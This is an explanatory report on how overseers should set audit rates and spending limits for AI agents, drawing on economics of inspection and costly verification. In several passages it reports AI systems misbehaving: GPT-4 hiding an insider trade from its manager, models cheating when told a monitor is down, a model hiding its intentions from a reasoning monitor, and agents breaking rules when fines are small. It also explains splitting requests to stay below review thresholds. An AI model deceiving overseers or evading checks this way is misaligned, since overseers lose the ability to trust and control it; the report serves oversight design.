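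*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing AI agents at random as well as in response to warning signs, because agents could learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* applies a similar idea to testing. A misaligned AI system that cannot tell tests from real tasks may reveal itself during a test or behave well during real work in case it is a test, and either outcome helps the overseer.

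### How people respond to inspections

Laboratory experiments give the penalty paradox only partial support. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), by Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker, describes two experiments in which some participants could steal money and others could pay to inspect them. Inspectors inspected less when the punishment was heavier, as the theory predicts. But participants also stole less, which the theory rules out. Rauhut and Junker think the paradox requires more strategic foresight than people have. An AI system trained over millions of rounds might behave more as the theory predicts than people do, but it could also learn too slowly or too crudely to reach the equilibrium.

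Benjamin Olken tested a much larger change in the audit rate in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a field experiment covering more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages faced the usual 4% chance of a government audit. Others learned before building began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each road should have cost. The gap between this estimate and the reported cost was about 28% of spending in villages with the usual audit rate, and about eight percentage points lower in villages where an audit was certain.

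This is strong evidence that audits deter, because a lottery decided which villages got them. But even with p at 100%, most of the money that would have gone missing without audits still did, as the formula predicts when penalties are mild or auditors miss a lot. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, which an auditor would find harder to fault than a false invoice.

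Extra inspections achieved less in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment on 960 industrial plants, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and co-authors worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for half of them. The extra visits were assigned at random. Compliance with pollution standards rose only slightly, and average emissions did not clearly fall. The regulator mostly reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, so F was close to zero for an ordinary violator and more visits changed little.

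Duflo and her co-authors also estimated that the visits the regulator chose for itself reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The regulator had a good idea of which plants were the worst, and those plants could not easily hide it. The case for random checks is stronger when the overseer lacks such knowledge, or when the proposer can change whatever the overseer uses to choose what to check.

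People can respond only to the audit rate they think they face. *Location Matters* (2025), a study of small businesses and tax in Indonesia, distinguishes the actual probability of detection from the probability taxpayers perceive, and notes that several earlier studies find compliance follows the perceived probability more closely. Olken's villages received an official announcement of the audits, but an overseer who raises the audit rate without telling the proposer may see no effect until the proposer has been through enough checks to notice.

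### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Princeton, built an inspection game in which AI systems play both sides. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a fuller examination. The solver earns r_A if its answer passes an audit or escapes one, and a lower amount, r_M, if an audit finds the answer bad. It also receives a bonus, Ω, for a bad answer. The bonus represents the way ordinary training can favour answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every audit and pays r_fp for a false alarm. At the equilibrium,

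share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

With perfect checks and no penalty for false alarms, these formulas reduce to those of the inspection game above, with Ω equal to the gain g and r_A − r_M equal to g + F. The penalty paradox appears here too, because the solver's punishment affects only the audit rate. If the auditor earns 10 points for each catch and loses 1 point for each audit, 10% of answers are bad at the equilibrium, however harshly the designer punishes the solver.

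Two systems that learn from each other may never reach this equilibrium, because nothing drives them towards it. The Princeton group therefore changes the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor under it, and scores the pair on separate problems. It then chooses the next set by Thompson sampling, which favours sets with good results so far but still tries those whose results are uncertain. The score is 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer that it catches, 0.1 when the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong answer that the auditor misses. The group aims to keep the pair near a state with good answers and few audits, which fixed rewards cannot sustain.

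The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined. The auditor then wrote a single test meant to make the program fail, or let it pass. Over 80 rounds of training with changing rewards, the share of the solver's responses that were wrong answers fell from 0.619 to 0.286. Two versions with fixed rewards ended at 0.608 and 0.598, and a solver trained without an auditor ended at 0.622.

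The improvement carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. On 400 of these, the solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than that version, and it scored lower than the original model on the designers' scale. Agarwal and colleagues think the solver had learned when to decline on easier problems and misjudged the harder ones.

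Each method was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck, although a fall to less than half the rate of every alternative is large. A bigger limitation for an overseer is that the training program ran every solution against known tests, including solutions the auditor had passed, so it could penalize mistakes the auditor missed. A company reviewing a warehouse refit has no such tests. The study is decent evidence that rewards that change can work better than fixed ones, but it does not test how often to check when each check is expensive.

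### What counts as a penalty for an AI system

An employee who loses a bonus may be more careful next month, but a penalty in one session does not affect a language model in the next unless someone adds it to the model's prompt, stored notes or later training. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define a model as having an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, regardless of what the model wants. On this definition, g and F are rewards in a training run, and checking a deployed agent deters nothing unless the result reaches the agent in some form.

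Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of this kind in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to score highly with a cheap automatic grader whose scores did not always reflect quality. They audited a random share of its answers with a better grader. An audited answer received the better grader's score, minus a fine if the cheap grader had overrated it by too much. The three main versions audited 2%, 5% and 20% of answers, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 per unit of excess, so the audit rate times the fine was always 1.

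Frequent audits with small fines worked best, although Becker's model predicts that all three should deter equally well. AI judges compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before this training. They preferred the trained model's answers 71.4% of the time at a 20% audit rate and 67.2% at a 2% rate, which is barely above the 66.6% with no audits. The researchers attribute part of the difference to how models learn. A rare, enormous fine produces a few extreme examples that dominate each update, so the model learns less from the others.

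This gives a practical reason for the cap on F in the three proposals. A developer can set any fine in a reward function, but beyond some point a larger fine no longer deters more. The evidence comes from a model far smaller than those that companies use as agents, so the best balance between audits and fines could be quite different for the larger models.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tried a predictable rule, which audited an answer whenever the cheap grader scored it much higher than another grader did. This gave the best result of any partial audit (73.1%), but as the model changed during training, the rule audited 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The model may have been learning to keep its answers just below the threshold, though the difference is small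 enough to be chance.

Penalties in training can also reduce d. *Truthgate* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60%. When the developers trained too hard against the first monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. An overseer who raises F in this way could need a higher audit rate than before.

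A company can also replace an agent or take away its access, which protects the company from further bad proposals whether or not the agent cares. This deters the agent only if training or instructions have led it to act as though access mattered. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which language-model agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and carried on. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. For Anchor, F may have been zero or negative. The paper points out that courts, contracts and liability still work on the organisations that run agents. If a supplier runs the agent and pays a contractual penalty for each bad proposal, the supplier is the proposer in the model, and its g and F are sums of money.

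### Whether models react to a stated chance of detection

A model can also respond to information about oversight in its prompt. In an early example from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons from the manager. More recent experiments vary the oversight described in the prompt.

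Proposers react most clearly to whether a monitor is running at all. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model attempted coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. It never cheated in 100 attempts when told that the monitor was active, but it cheated in 16% of attempts when told that the monitor was down. The researchers then trained the model on artificial documents that made it less likely to doubt such messages, and cheating during the supposed outage rose to 58%. The original rate therefore seems to have been low partly because the model suspected a trick and, in terms of the formula, did not believe that p was zero.

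Models differ a lot in how they react to checking. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea of a guardian, someone whose presence discourages an offence. With a cue of this kind, GPT-5.6 still cheated in 75% of episodes, down from 97% without it. The cue made no clear difference to a DeepSeek model (67% without it and 63% with it) or a Qwen model (68% and 70%). The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

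Bańka and Chudziak varied the audit rate, with GPT-4.1 as both trader and risk manager. The risk manager approved few bad trades at any audit rate. But it also turned down borderline trades that lacked claims it could check, and that rule may explain most of this result. The result therefore does not show that the audit rate deterred the trader.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, come closest to testing Becker's prediction. They asked twelve models, acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Some prompts did not mention enforcement. Others described an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine.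 Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a $2,400 fine would not make it unprofitable even if an audit were certain. A $7,200 fine would make it unprofitable if the chance of an audit were above one in three.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and did not mention enforcement, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the unlikely audit and the small fine reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. With the likely audit and the large fine, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time. It seems to have treated the small fine as a price. The researchers compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

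Each combination of model and prompt had at most 25 trials, but the fall for Gemini 3 Flash is far too large to be noise. The chance of an audit and the size of the fine rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The company would pay the fine, not the model, so the experiment measures how a model weighs its employer's costs. The prompts described the chance of an audit only in words, so the results don't show the audit rate at which a model's behaviour changes. The formula's 25% for medium proposals remains untested on language models.

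Other information in the prompt can matter more than the audit rate. When the prompt stated the rule as plain fact and the fine was small, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. With the same wording and fine, an urgent deadline pushed compliance to 9% or below in all twelve models. An overseer who relies on a stated audit rate should therefore test its effect under the pressures the agent will face in use.

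For models like Gemini 3 Flash, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompt. This makes sense if the true audit rate is below the deterrent rate, because the model could use the figures to work out that it would gain on average by breaking the rule. If the audit rate is high enough to deter, the overseer has good reason to state it.

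## How the checking rate should depend on the size of the request

The deterrent rate applies to proposals that are either good or bad. Many proposals deserve some money, but less than the proposer wants. An agent that asks for $5 million to refit a warehouse may know that a $1 million refit would serve the company just as well, but the company can find this out only by paying for a check. Economists call this problem costly state verification. In their models, the audit rate depends on the size of the request.

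### Which claims to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an owner who knows what an investment earned and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If the payment without an audit depended on the owner's report, the owner would report whatever led to the smallest payment. The investor therefore receives a fixed sum unless there is an audit, and the owner can pay less only after one. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract requires an audit when the return falls below a cutoff. An ordinary bond works this way, since the firm either pays a fixed amount or declares bankruptcy, in which case auditors examine the books.

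Claims need checking when they benefit whoever makes them. An owner gains by reporting a low return, so low reports need checking. An agent that wants resources gains by reporting a valuable project, so by the same logic, an overseer should check large requests and leave small ones alone.

Auditing every report of a low return is wasteful. Suppose an investment earns either $100,000 or $200,000, and the owner owes the investor $40,000 after a low return and $80,000 after a high one. An owner caught lying in an audit keeps nothing. After a high return, an honest owner keeps $120,000, while one who reports a low return and isn't audited keeps $160,000. If the investor audits low reports with probability p, lying earns an average of $160,000 × (1 − p), which is no better than honesty once p reaches 25%. Auditing every low report therefore takes four times as many audits as are needed to keep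 the owner honest.

Townsend uses a two-outcome example to show that random audits can make one side better off without making the other worse off, and acknowledges that this limits his results for audits that happen with certainty. If losing everything would be unboundedly bad for the owner, the investor can set the audit rate arbitrarily close to zero. There is then no best rate, because a slightly lower one always does slightly better.

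Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) later worked out random auditing schemes in more detail. In both models, someone whose report is found truthful in an audit receives a reward, such as a tax rebate. The reward makes honesty more attractive, so the auditor can deter lies with fewer audits.

### A spending limit with checks above it

In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) apply these ideas to a company whose headquarters provides capital to a division. Only the division manager knows which of three productivity levels the division's project has, and the manager always wants more capital. Headquarters can check the level at a cost, with any probability it chooses. In the best procedure, the manager receives a spending limit and can either stay within it or ask for more and risk a check.

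Suppose the warehouse refit deserves $1 million, $3 million or $5 million, and the limit, A, is $1 million. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The manager spends up to $1 million without a check, or requests $3 million or $5 million.
2. Headquarters draws lots to decide whether to check a larger request.
3. If a check confirms the request, headquarters grants it in full. If the check exposes an exaggeration, the manager gets nothing.
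4. If no check takes place, headquarters grants an amount z, which may be less than the request.

A manager whose refit deserves only $1 million expects (1 − p)·z from an exaggerated request, compared with a certain A from staying within the limit. Exaggeration stops paying when

p = 1 − A/z

This relationship comes from *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), whose model includes Harris and Raviv's as a special case.

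| Request | Granted without a check (z) | Audit rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $2.5 million | 60% |
| $3 million | $3 million | 67% |
| $5 million | $4 million | 75% |
| $5 million | $5 million | 80% |

The more capital a manager would get from an unaudited request, the more often headquarters audits. Headquarters can therefore audit less often by granting only part of each unaudited request, or by raising the limit so that managers have less reason to exceed it. Both methods distort investment, and Harris and Raviv find that highly productive projects can receive too little capital and unproductive ones too much.

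At $20,000 a check, neither saving is worthwhile for the refit. Granting $4 million instead of $5 million saves an average of $1,000 per request, but leaves a quarter of the deserving $5 million refits $1 million short. Raising the limit to $2 million saves $4,000 per $5 million request, but gives an unnecessary $1 million to every refit that needs only $1 million. These concessions make more sense when a check is expensive relative to the project's cost. *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) likewise finds that headquarters should delegate more when investigations cost more.

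The table assumes that a check always exposes an exaggeration. If a check exposes only 80% of exaggerations, headquarters has to divide the rates for full grants by 0.8, and the rate for a $5 million request rises from 80% to 100%. Above $5 million, exaggeration would pay even if headquarters checked every request.

### When the proposer wants only a little too much

Harris and Raviv's manager would accept any amount of money. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a milder conflict, where the proposer wants more than the overseer would grant, but not an unlimited amount. They study a rule called a threshold with an escape clause, which lets the proposer choose freely up to a threshold and get more only if a check shows that the project deserves it. Similarly, some companies let sales staff offer discounts up to a certain percentage but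 require a supervisor's approval for larger ones.

To see how much depends on the size of the conflict, suppose each project deserves between $1 million and $5 million, with every amount equally likely. Giving a project x million dollars too much or too little costs the company x²/2 million dollars, and a perfect check costs $20,000.

If the proposer always wants $500,000 too much, the best rule without checks is a limit of $4.5 million. Most projects get $500,000 too much, and the average cost is about $104,000 per project. With checks, the best threshold is $1.2 million, and the company checks every project that deserves more than $1.4 million. The average cost falls to about $18,700, nearly all of it for checks. Projects that deserve between $1.2 million and $1.4 million get only $1.2 million, because the shortfall costs the company less than a check would.

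If the proposer is biased toward overspending by only $100,000, the company loses just $5,000 on each oversized project. Paying $20,000 to prevent that loss isn't worthwhile, so the company should set a limit of $4.9 million and check nothing. In this example, checks become worthwhile when the bias exceeds $200,000. The switch is this abrupt only because every project size is equally likely.

Halac and Yared prove that a threshold with an escape clause is the best rule when checks cost little enough. Checking everything is never best, because the overseer can grant the smallest amount any project deserves without a check. When checks cost more, the overseer may do better by checking only medium-sized requests. This stops proposers with small projects from requesting medium amounts, and avoids the cost of checking the largest requests.

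To get this saving, the overseer has to overfund some projects. Proposers with medium-sized projects could avoid a check by claiming to have large ones, so the overseer has to make the check attractive by giving them more than their projects warrant. It also has to overfund the largest projects, so that the unchecked amount is too big to tempt proposers with smaller projects. The rule therefore works only if the overseer pays the promised amount even after a check shows that less would be enough. This is a commitment to the size of the grant, which differs from a commitment to an audit rate. An overseer who would cut the grant after seeing the result should use the threshold with an escape clause whenever checks are worth having.

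### Several proposers at once

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, 2014) studies proposers who compete for something only one of them can have. Under the best rule, the overseer names a favourite in advance. If nobody else claims a high enough value, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise the overseer checks the proposer with the highest claimed value minus the cost of a check, and that proposer wins if the claim is true.

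Suppose two agents want the same budget, each project is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $1 million, and a check costs $20,000. The favourite should then win automatically if the other agent claims less than $200,000. When the other agent's project is worth $200,000, the average gain from being able to switch to it if the favourite's project is worse equals the $20,000 cost of a check. The rule earns the company about $649,300 on average after paying for checks. Always checking the higher claim earns $646,700, and picking an agent without any check earns $500,000. If a check cost $80,000, the rule's advantage over always checking would grow from under $3,000 to about $21,000.

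An agent with a weak project gains nothing by exaggerating under this rule, because any false claim that would win is checked. The rule assumes that the projects' values are independent, which would not hold if two agents wanted to refit the same warehouse.

Sometimes an overseer can fund every proposer but check only a few, like the finance team with time for ten reviews a week. Brzustowski and Erlanson find that each proposer should then choose between a fixed allowance without a check and a larger request that enters a lottery for the available checks. In one example with two proposers and one check, the allowance is about 16% of the most that any project could deserve, or about $800,000 if the maximum is $5 million. The chance of a check rises with the size of the request. Honest proposers who ask for more benefit from a check, because they receive the full amount if checked and less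 if not. Some checks may go unused when few proposers ask for more than the allowance, because checking the others achieves nothing.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models a large population of proposers. Each proposer has a true type and reports a type. A report brings a payment, and a false report brings a penalty if the overseer checks it. Checks are perfect, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. The overseer announces an audit rate for each reported type. If several patterns of honest and false reports could be stable, the paper assumes that the proposers settle on the one that hurts the overseer most.

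The proposer's gains from the three example proposals can serve as payments of 1 for a small project, 5 for a medium one and 50 for a large one. If the penalty is the payment plus 20 and the audit rate is p, a proposer with a small project who claims a medium one expects 5 − 25p, compared with 1 for honesty. The audit rate for medium claims must therefore be above 16% to deter the false claim. For large claims, the expected gain is 50 − 70p, so the rate must be above 70%. Small claims need no checks, because nobody gains by understating a project.

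Das and colleagues prove that, for any audit rates, there is a cutoff below which proposers lie and above which they are honest. An algorithm can use this cutoff structure to quickly find rates that come as close as the overseer likes to the best possible result, though an exact optimum may not exist. In their two-type example, everyone lies when the audit rate for high claims is below 25% and is honest when it is above. At exactly 25%, proposers are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie, giving the overseer a payoff of 0.25. Just above 25%, the payoff jumps to nearly 1.875, then falls slowly as the overseer checks more often.

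They also show that an overseer who doesn't know the mix of proposers can learn good checking rates over many rounds. When each check has a cost, adjusting the rates after seeing the reports brings no further gain, as long as penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments.

If a fixed budget allows too few checks, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims the largest type, however the overseer allocates the checks. The critical number of checks per proposer is the difference between the two highest payments divided by the highest penalty. In the example above, this is (50 − 5)/70, or about 64 checks for every hundred proposers. With only ten checks per hundred, a proposer who claims a large project along with everyone else faces a 10% audit rate and expects a gain of 43, far more than honesty would bring. Above the critical number, the overseer can threaten to concentrate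 its checks on the largest claims if more arrive than expected, but to do so it has to know how many to expect from honest proposers.

### Paying for a check after a cheap signal

An overseer can see the size of a request without effort, and may have other signals that take little effort to observe. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays an AI provider based on results but cannot see which model the provider uses. The customer first sees a rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

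In one example, a better model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. The rough signal carries no information, and an inspection costs 1. If the customer always inspects and pays 1 for good work, the payment and the inspection use up the whole benefit. The customer can instead commit to inspecting with probability p and paying 1/p when an inspection finds good work. The provider still earns 1 on average, which covers its cost, and the customer keeps 1 − p.

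At a 10% inspection rate, the customer keeps 0.9 and promises a payment of 10. At 1%, the customer keeps 0.99 and promises 100. The customer can always gain by inspecting less and promising more, but if it never inspects, the provider has no reason to use the better model. Saig and colleagues prove that committed random inspection often has no optimum for this reason. Townsend's audit rate also shrinks towards zero, with ever harsher punishments instead of ever larger payments.

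An optimum is guaranteed to exist under either of two realistic restrictions. One is that the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate, so it inspects at random only when it is indifferent about inspecting. The other is that an inspection can reduce a payment but never increase it. In the example, the second restriction removes the benefit of random inspection. The customer would have to promise at least 1/p even when it did not inspect, so it might as well inspect every time. In some other cases, random inspection still helps under either restriction.

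Saig and colleagues also calculated contracts from benchmark data. With three OpenAI models and 805 prompts, the best contract inspected only short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer that beat a reference answer and $0.03 for any long one. The customer gained 14% more than under the best contract whose inspections did not depend on answer length. In a similar calculation for coding tasks, as inspections became more expensive, the best policy went from inspecting solutions that passed both initial tests, to inspecting those that failed both, to inspecting none.

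These calculations assume that each model keeps producing answers of the same length. A provider that knew the contract could make its answers shorter or longer. A proposer can similarly manipulate the size of its requests.

### Splitting a large project into small requests

If the overseer never checks requests below a threshold, an agent can avoid scrutiny of a $5 million refit by splitting it into 5,000 requests for $1,000 each. Writing that many requests would take a human manager months but a language model very little time.

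Suppose the overseer checks each request with probability p, and a check on any piece exposes the whole project with probability d. If the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance of catching at least one of k pieces is

1 − (1 − p·d)^k

| Audit rate per request | 10 pieces of $500,000 | 100 pieces of $50,000 | 5,000 pieces of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% | 98% |
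| 1% | 8% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The table uses d = 80%, which is also the chance that a single check on the whole project would catch it. Even with a very low audit rate, the company catches a project split into thousands of pieces, but it may do so late. At 0.1%, it would spend about $1.2 million on average on the $1,000 pieces before it caught one or the project was complete. A check on the whole project before it started would leave an expected loss of $1 million. To match that on a split project, the company needs to audit about 0.12% of $1,000 pieces or 6% of $50,000 pieces, assuming that it stops the project at the first catch. Either rate means about six checks if the project runs to its full $5 million.

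Deterrence gives another minimum. Splitting the project divides the proposer's gain, g, among k pieces, but a catch still costs the full penalty, F. The deterrent rate for each piece is therefore

p = (g/k)/(d·(g/k + F))

With g = 50 and F = 20, the minimum rate is 3% for $50,000 pieces and 0.06% for $1,000 pieces. The rates that deter ordinary bad proposals of these sizes, 25% and 6%, are already higher, so an overseer who uses them needs no extra checks against splitting. An overseer who follows the break-even rule checks no small or medium requests and should therefore add a minimum rate.

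This argument is weakest in assuming that a check on one piece can expose the whole project. A $1,000 order for shelving may look sensible even if the whole refit is a waste of money. If every piece looks sensible by itself, d is close to zero and a minimum checking rate catches few bad projects. The checks may also all miss the same flaw. If 20% of bad projects have a flaw that no reviewer would notice, the catch rate cannot exceed 80%, however many pieces the overseer checks.

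A cumulative limit deals with this problem by making the overseer look at the pieces together. Once an agent's unchecked spending reaches a limit T, the overseer reviews all of it before approving more. With a lower T, the overseer sees a split project sooner but has to do reviews more often.

Let W be honest spending on small requests per week, c the cost of each review, and r the chance in a given week that the proposer starts splitting a bad project. Honest spending triggers W/T reviews a week. A proposer that starts just after a review can waste T before the next one. The weekly cost is therefore about c·W/T + r·T, and it is lowest when

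T = √(c·W/r)

With a hundred honest $1,000 requests a week, a $1,000 review and r = 1%, the best limit is $100,000. The company then carries out about one review a week, and reviews and expected losses together cost $2,000 a week. With no limit and no checks, the same 1% chance of losing $5 million would cost an average of $50,000 a week. The formula assumes that the review always recognises a split project. r is also hard to estimate, but because the formula uses its square root, an estimate four times too high only halves the limit.

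*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) derives a similar limit by extending Harris and Raviv's model to a stream of projects. Only the manager sees when a project arrives and how much should be spent on it, so the manager could invent projects. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and refills it over time. The manager pays for small projects from this account, so wasting money today leaves less to spend later. Headquarters checks projects above a size threshold and pays for them separately, even when the account holds enough to cover them. Only large projects are worth checking because a check costs the same for any project, while the harm from running down the account grows with the amount spent.

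Malenko treats each project as a single investment and so does not model splitting directly. But paying for a refit in small pieces would still drain the account, just as paying for invented projects would.

### Where an AI proposer may not fit

Division managers in these models know how much funding their projects merit, but a language model can write a confident case for a $5 million refit even when it cannot reliably judge whether a smaller one would do. Refusing to fund false claims will not deter such honest mistakes, so the break-even rule suits a language model better.

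Managers also want larger budgets for their own sake, whereas an agent trained to finish tasks may ask for extra money only because it makes success more likely. That case resembles Halac and Yared's mild conflict and calls for fewer checks. An agent with some other aim might need only $1,000 to do serious damage, and the size of its requests would then be a poor guide to the risk.

Malenko's spending account relies on the manager caring about future budgets. An agent that runs for one task and then shuts down may have no reason to save money for later, so the account would not make it careful. The balance would still cap what the agent could spend without a check.

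Several agents may also be copies of one model. Das and colleagues assume that each proposer is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports, but copies that reason alike could all change their claims together. Their worst-case assumption therefore seems sensible for AI proposers, even if it is pessimistic for unrelated people. Copies can also easily get around a limit that applies to each agent separately. Fifty agents with a $100,000 limit each could spend $5 million on one refit without triggering a review. The overseer should therefore count spending by project, supplier and sponsoring team as well as by agent.

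## Spot checks that measure the error rate, and when to reduce them

So far the company has assumed that 2% of proposals are bad. To estimate the real figure, it has to check some proposals that look fine, including small and medium ones that it wouldn't check under the break-even rule.

Suppose 1,000 medium proposals arrive in a year. The finance team checks the 50 that look most suspicious and finds that ten of them (20%) are bad. It still doesn't know the error rate among the other 950, which could be zero or 10%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) likewise point out, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, that a tester who goes looking for difficult cases can't conclude anything about an AI system's average performance.

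### Weighting each finding by its chance of selection

Random checks solve this problem, and not every proposal needs the same chance of being checked. Say the team flags 100 of the 1,000 proposals as risky and gives each a 50% chance of a check, while each of the other 900 has a 5% chance. The team carries out 95 checks and finds six bad proposals among the flagged ones and one among the rest.

Finding seven bad proposals in 95 checks gives an error rate of 7.4%, which is too high because the team mostly checked risky proposals. The team can correct for this by dividing each bad proposal it found by the chance that it would be checked. Six had a 50% chance, so each stands for about two bad proposals, and one had a 5% chance, so it stands for about 20. The estimate is therefore 6/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 32 bad proposals in 1,000, or 3.2%. If a check catches only 80% of bad proposals, the estimate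 rises to 40, or 4%.

The same method estimates losses. If a proposal has probability p of being checked and the check finds a loss of x, the overseer counts it as x/p. Each proposal then adds p·(x/p) = x to the estimate on average, so the estimated total is correct on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires the overseer to record each p at the time of the draw, and every p must be above zero, because the estimate would omit any losses from proposals that are never checked.

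A method that is right on average can still give an inaccurate estimate. Here, one bad proposal picked by the lottery contributes 20 of the 32 estimated bad proposals. If the lottery had skipped it, the estimate would have been 12.

### How to spread the checks

The overseer can reduce this uncertainty by choosing the audit rates well. A bad proposal adds L/p to the estimate with probability p and nothing otherwise, which gives a variance of L²·(1/p − 1). Since a share q of proposals are bad, the average variance per proposal is

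q·L²·(1/p − 1)

(If d is the same for every proposal, it doesn't affect the comparison.) Raising p slightly lowers this variance at a rate of q·L²/p² and costs c. In the best allocation, an extra dollar of checking reduces the variance by the same amount wherever the overseer spends it, so q·L²/(c·p²) is equal for all proposals. Solving for p gives

p = k·L·√q/√c

The budget determines k. If the formula gives some proposals a rate above 100%, the overseer checks all of them and divides the remaining budget among the others.

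The table applies this to a year with 4,000 small, 1,000 medium and 20 large proposals, all with q = 2%.

| Proposal | Rate relative to small | Rates if $100,000 covers all three sizes | Rates if the company checks every large proposal anyway and spends $100,000 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Medium | 16 | 1% | 9.8% |
| Large | 354 | 22% | 100% |

With only $100,000 for everything, the company would check four or five large proposals, ten medium ones and two or three small ones. This is the most precise plan it can afford, but the estimate would still be useless because its standard error would be about $5.6 million, while the losses that checks could reveal average about $2.5 million a year.

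The last column is more realistic, because the break-even rule already calls for a check on every large proposal. The other $100,000 buys about 98 medium checks and 25 small ones. Detectable losses on these two sizes average $864,000 a year, and the estimate from these checks has a standard error of about $620,000. The estimate is still rough because bad proposals are rare, and a hundred or so checks find only one or two of them. Checking both sizes at the same rate would cost about a third more for the same precision.

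The formula uses q, which the overseer is trying to estimate. As with the cumulative spending limit, the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. But a guess of zero would mean no checks at all, so every class of proposals should have a minimum checking rate.

A company that checks 6% of small proposals and 25% of medium ones for deterrence gets a better estimate at no extra cost, with a standard error of about $350,000. But if the proposer responds to checking, the checks measure q only at those audit rates, so finding few bad proposals at a 25% rate would not show that the company could stop checking.

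### Auditors, tax agencies and AI labels

Auditors of company accounts have long used a similar method called monetary-unit sampling. They select dollars, for instance every 500,000th one from a random starting point, and examine the item each one belongs to. An interval of $500,000 would pick every $5 million proposal, 10% of the $50,000 ones and 0.2% of the $1,000 ones. The chance of selection is proportional to size, as it is in the formula when q and c are the same for all items. In the three proposals, a large check costs 200 times as much as a small one, so under the formula the chance of a check rises less steeply with size.

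Tax agencies need to catch evasion and measure it. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most audits because something about the return suggests misreporting, and it audits a separate random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also uses the random audits to improve its targeting, because otherwise it would learn only about the kinds of returns it already suspected.

Peter Henderson, Ben Chugg and colleagues worked with the US Internal Revenue Service on a way to choose audits that both recover revenue and measure unpaid tax, described in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2023). Their method groups returns by how much extra tax a model predicts an audit would recover. It selects from the promising groups more often but gives every return a known chance of an audit. On real audit data, it recovered about as much as methods designed only to maximize revenue,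 and it also gave an unbiased estimate of unpaid tax.

An overseer of AI systems could copy this by auditing flagged proposals at a high rate and all others at a low one. The Gujarat inspectors' success at choosing which plants to visit suggests that an overseer who gave up targeting altogether would catch fewer bad proposals with the same number of audits. But a company with a new AI agent lacks the tax agency's decades of audited returns, so its risk scores may be little better than guesses.

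Researchers who use AI to label data face a similar choice, since they can afford human labels for only some items. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès start from a model's prediction for every item and use human labels to correct the total. The best probability of requesting a human label for an item is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that kind of item. The formula above has the same form, with L·√q as the typical (root-mean-square) loss. Zrnic and Candès also mix in some uniform sampling, in case the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong.

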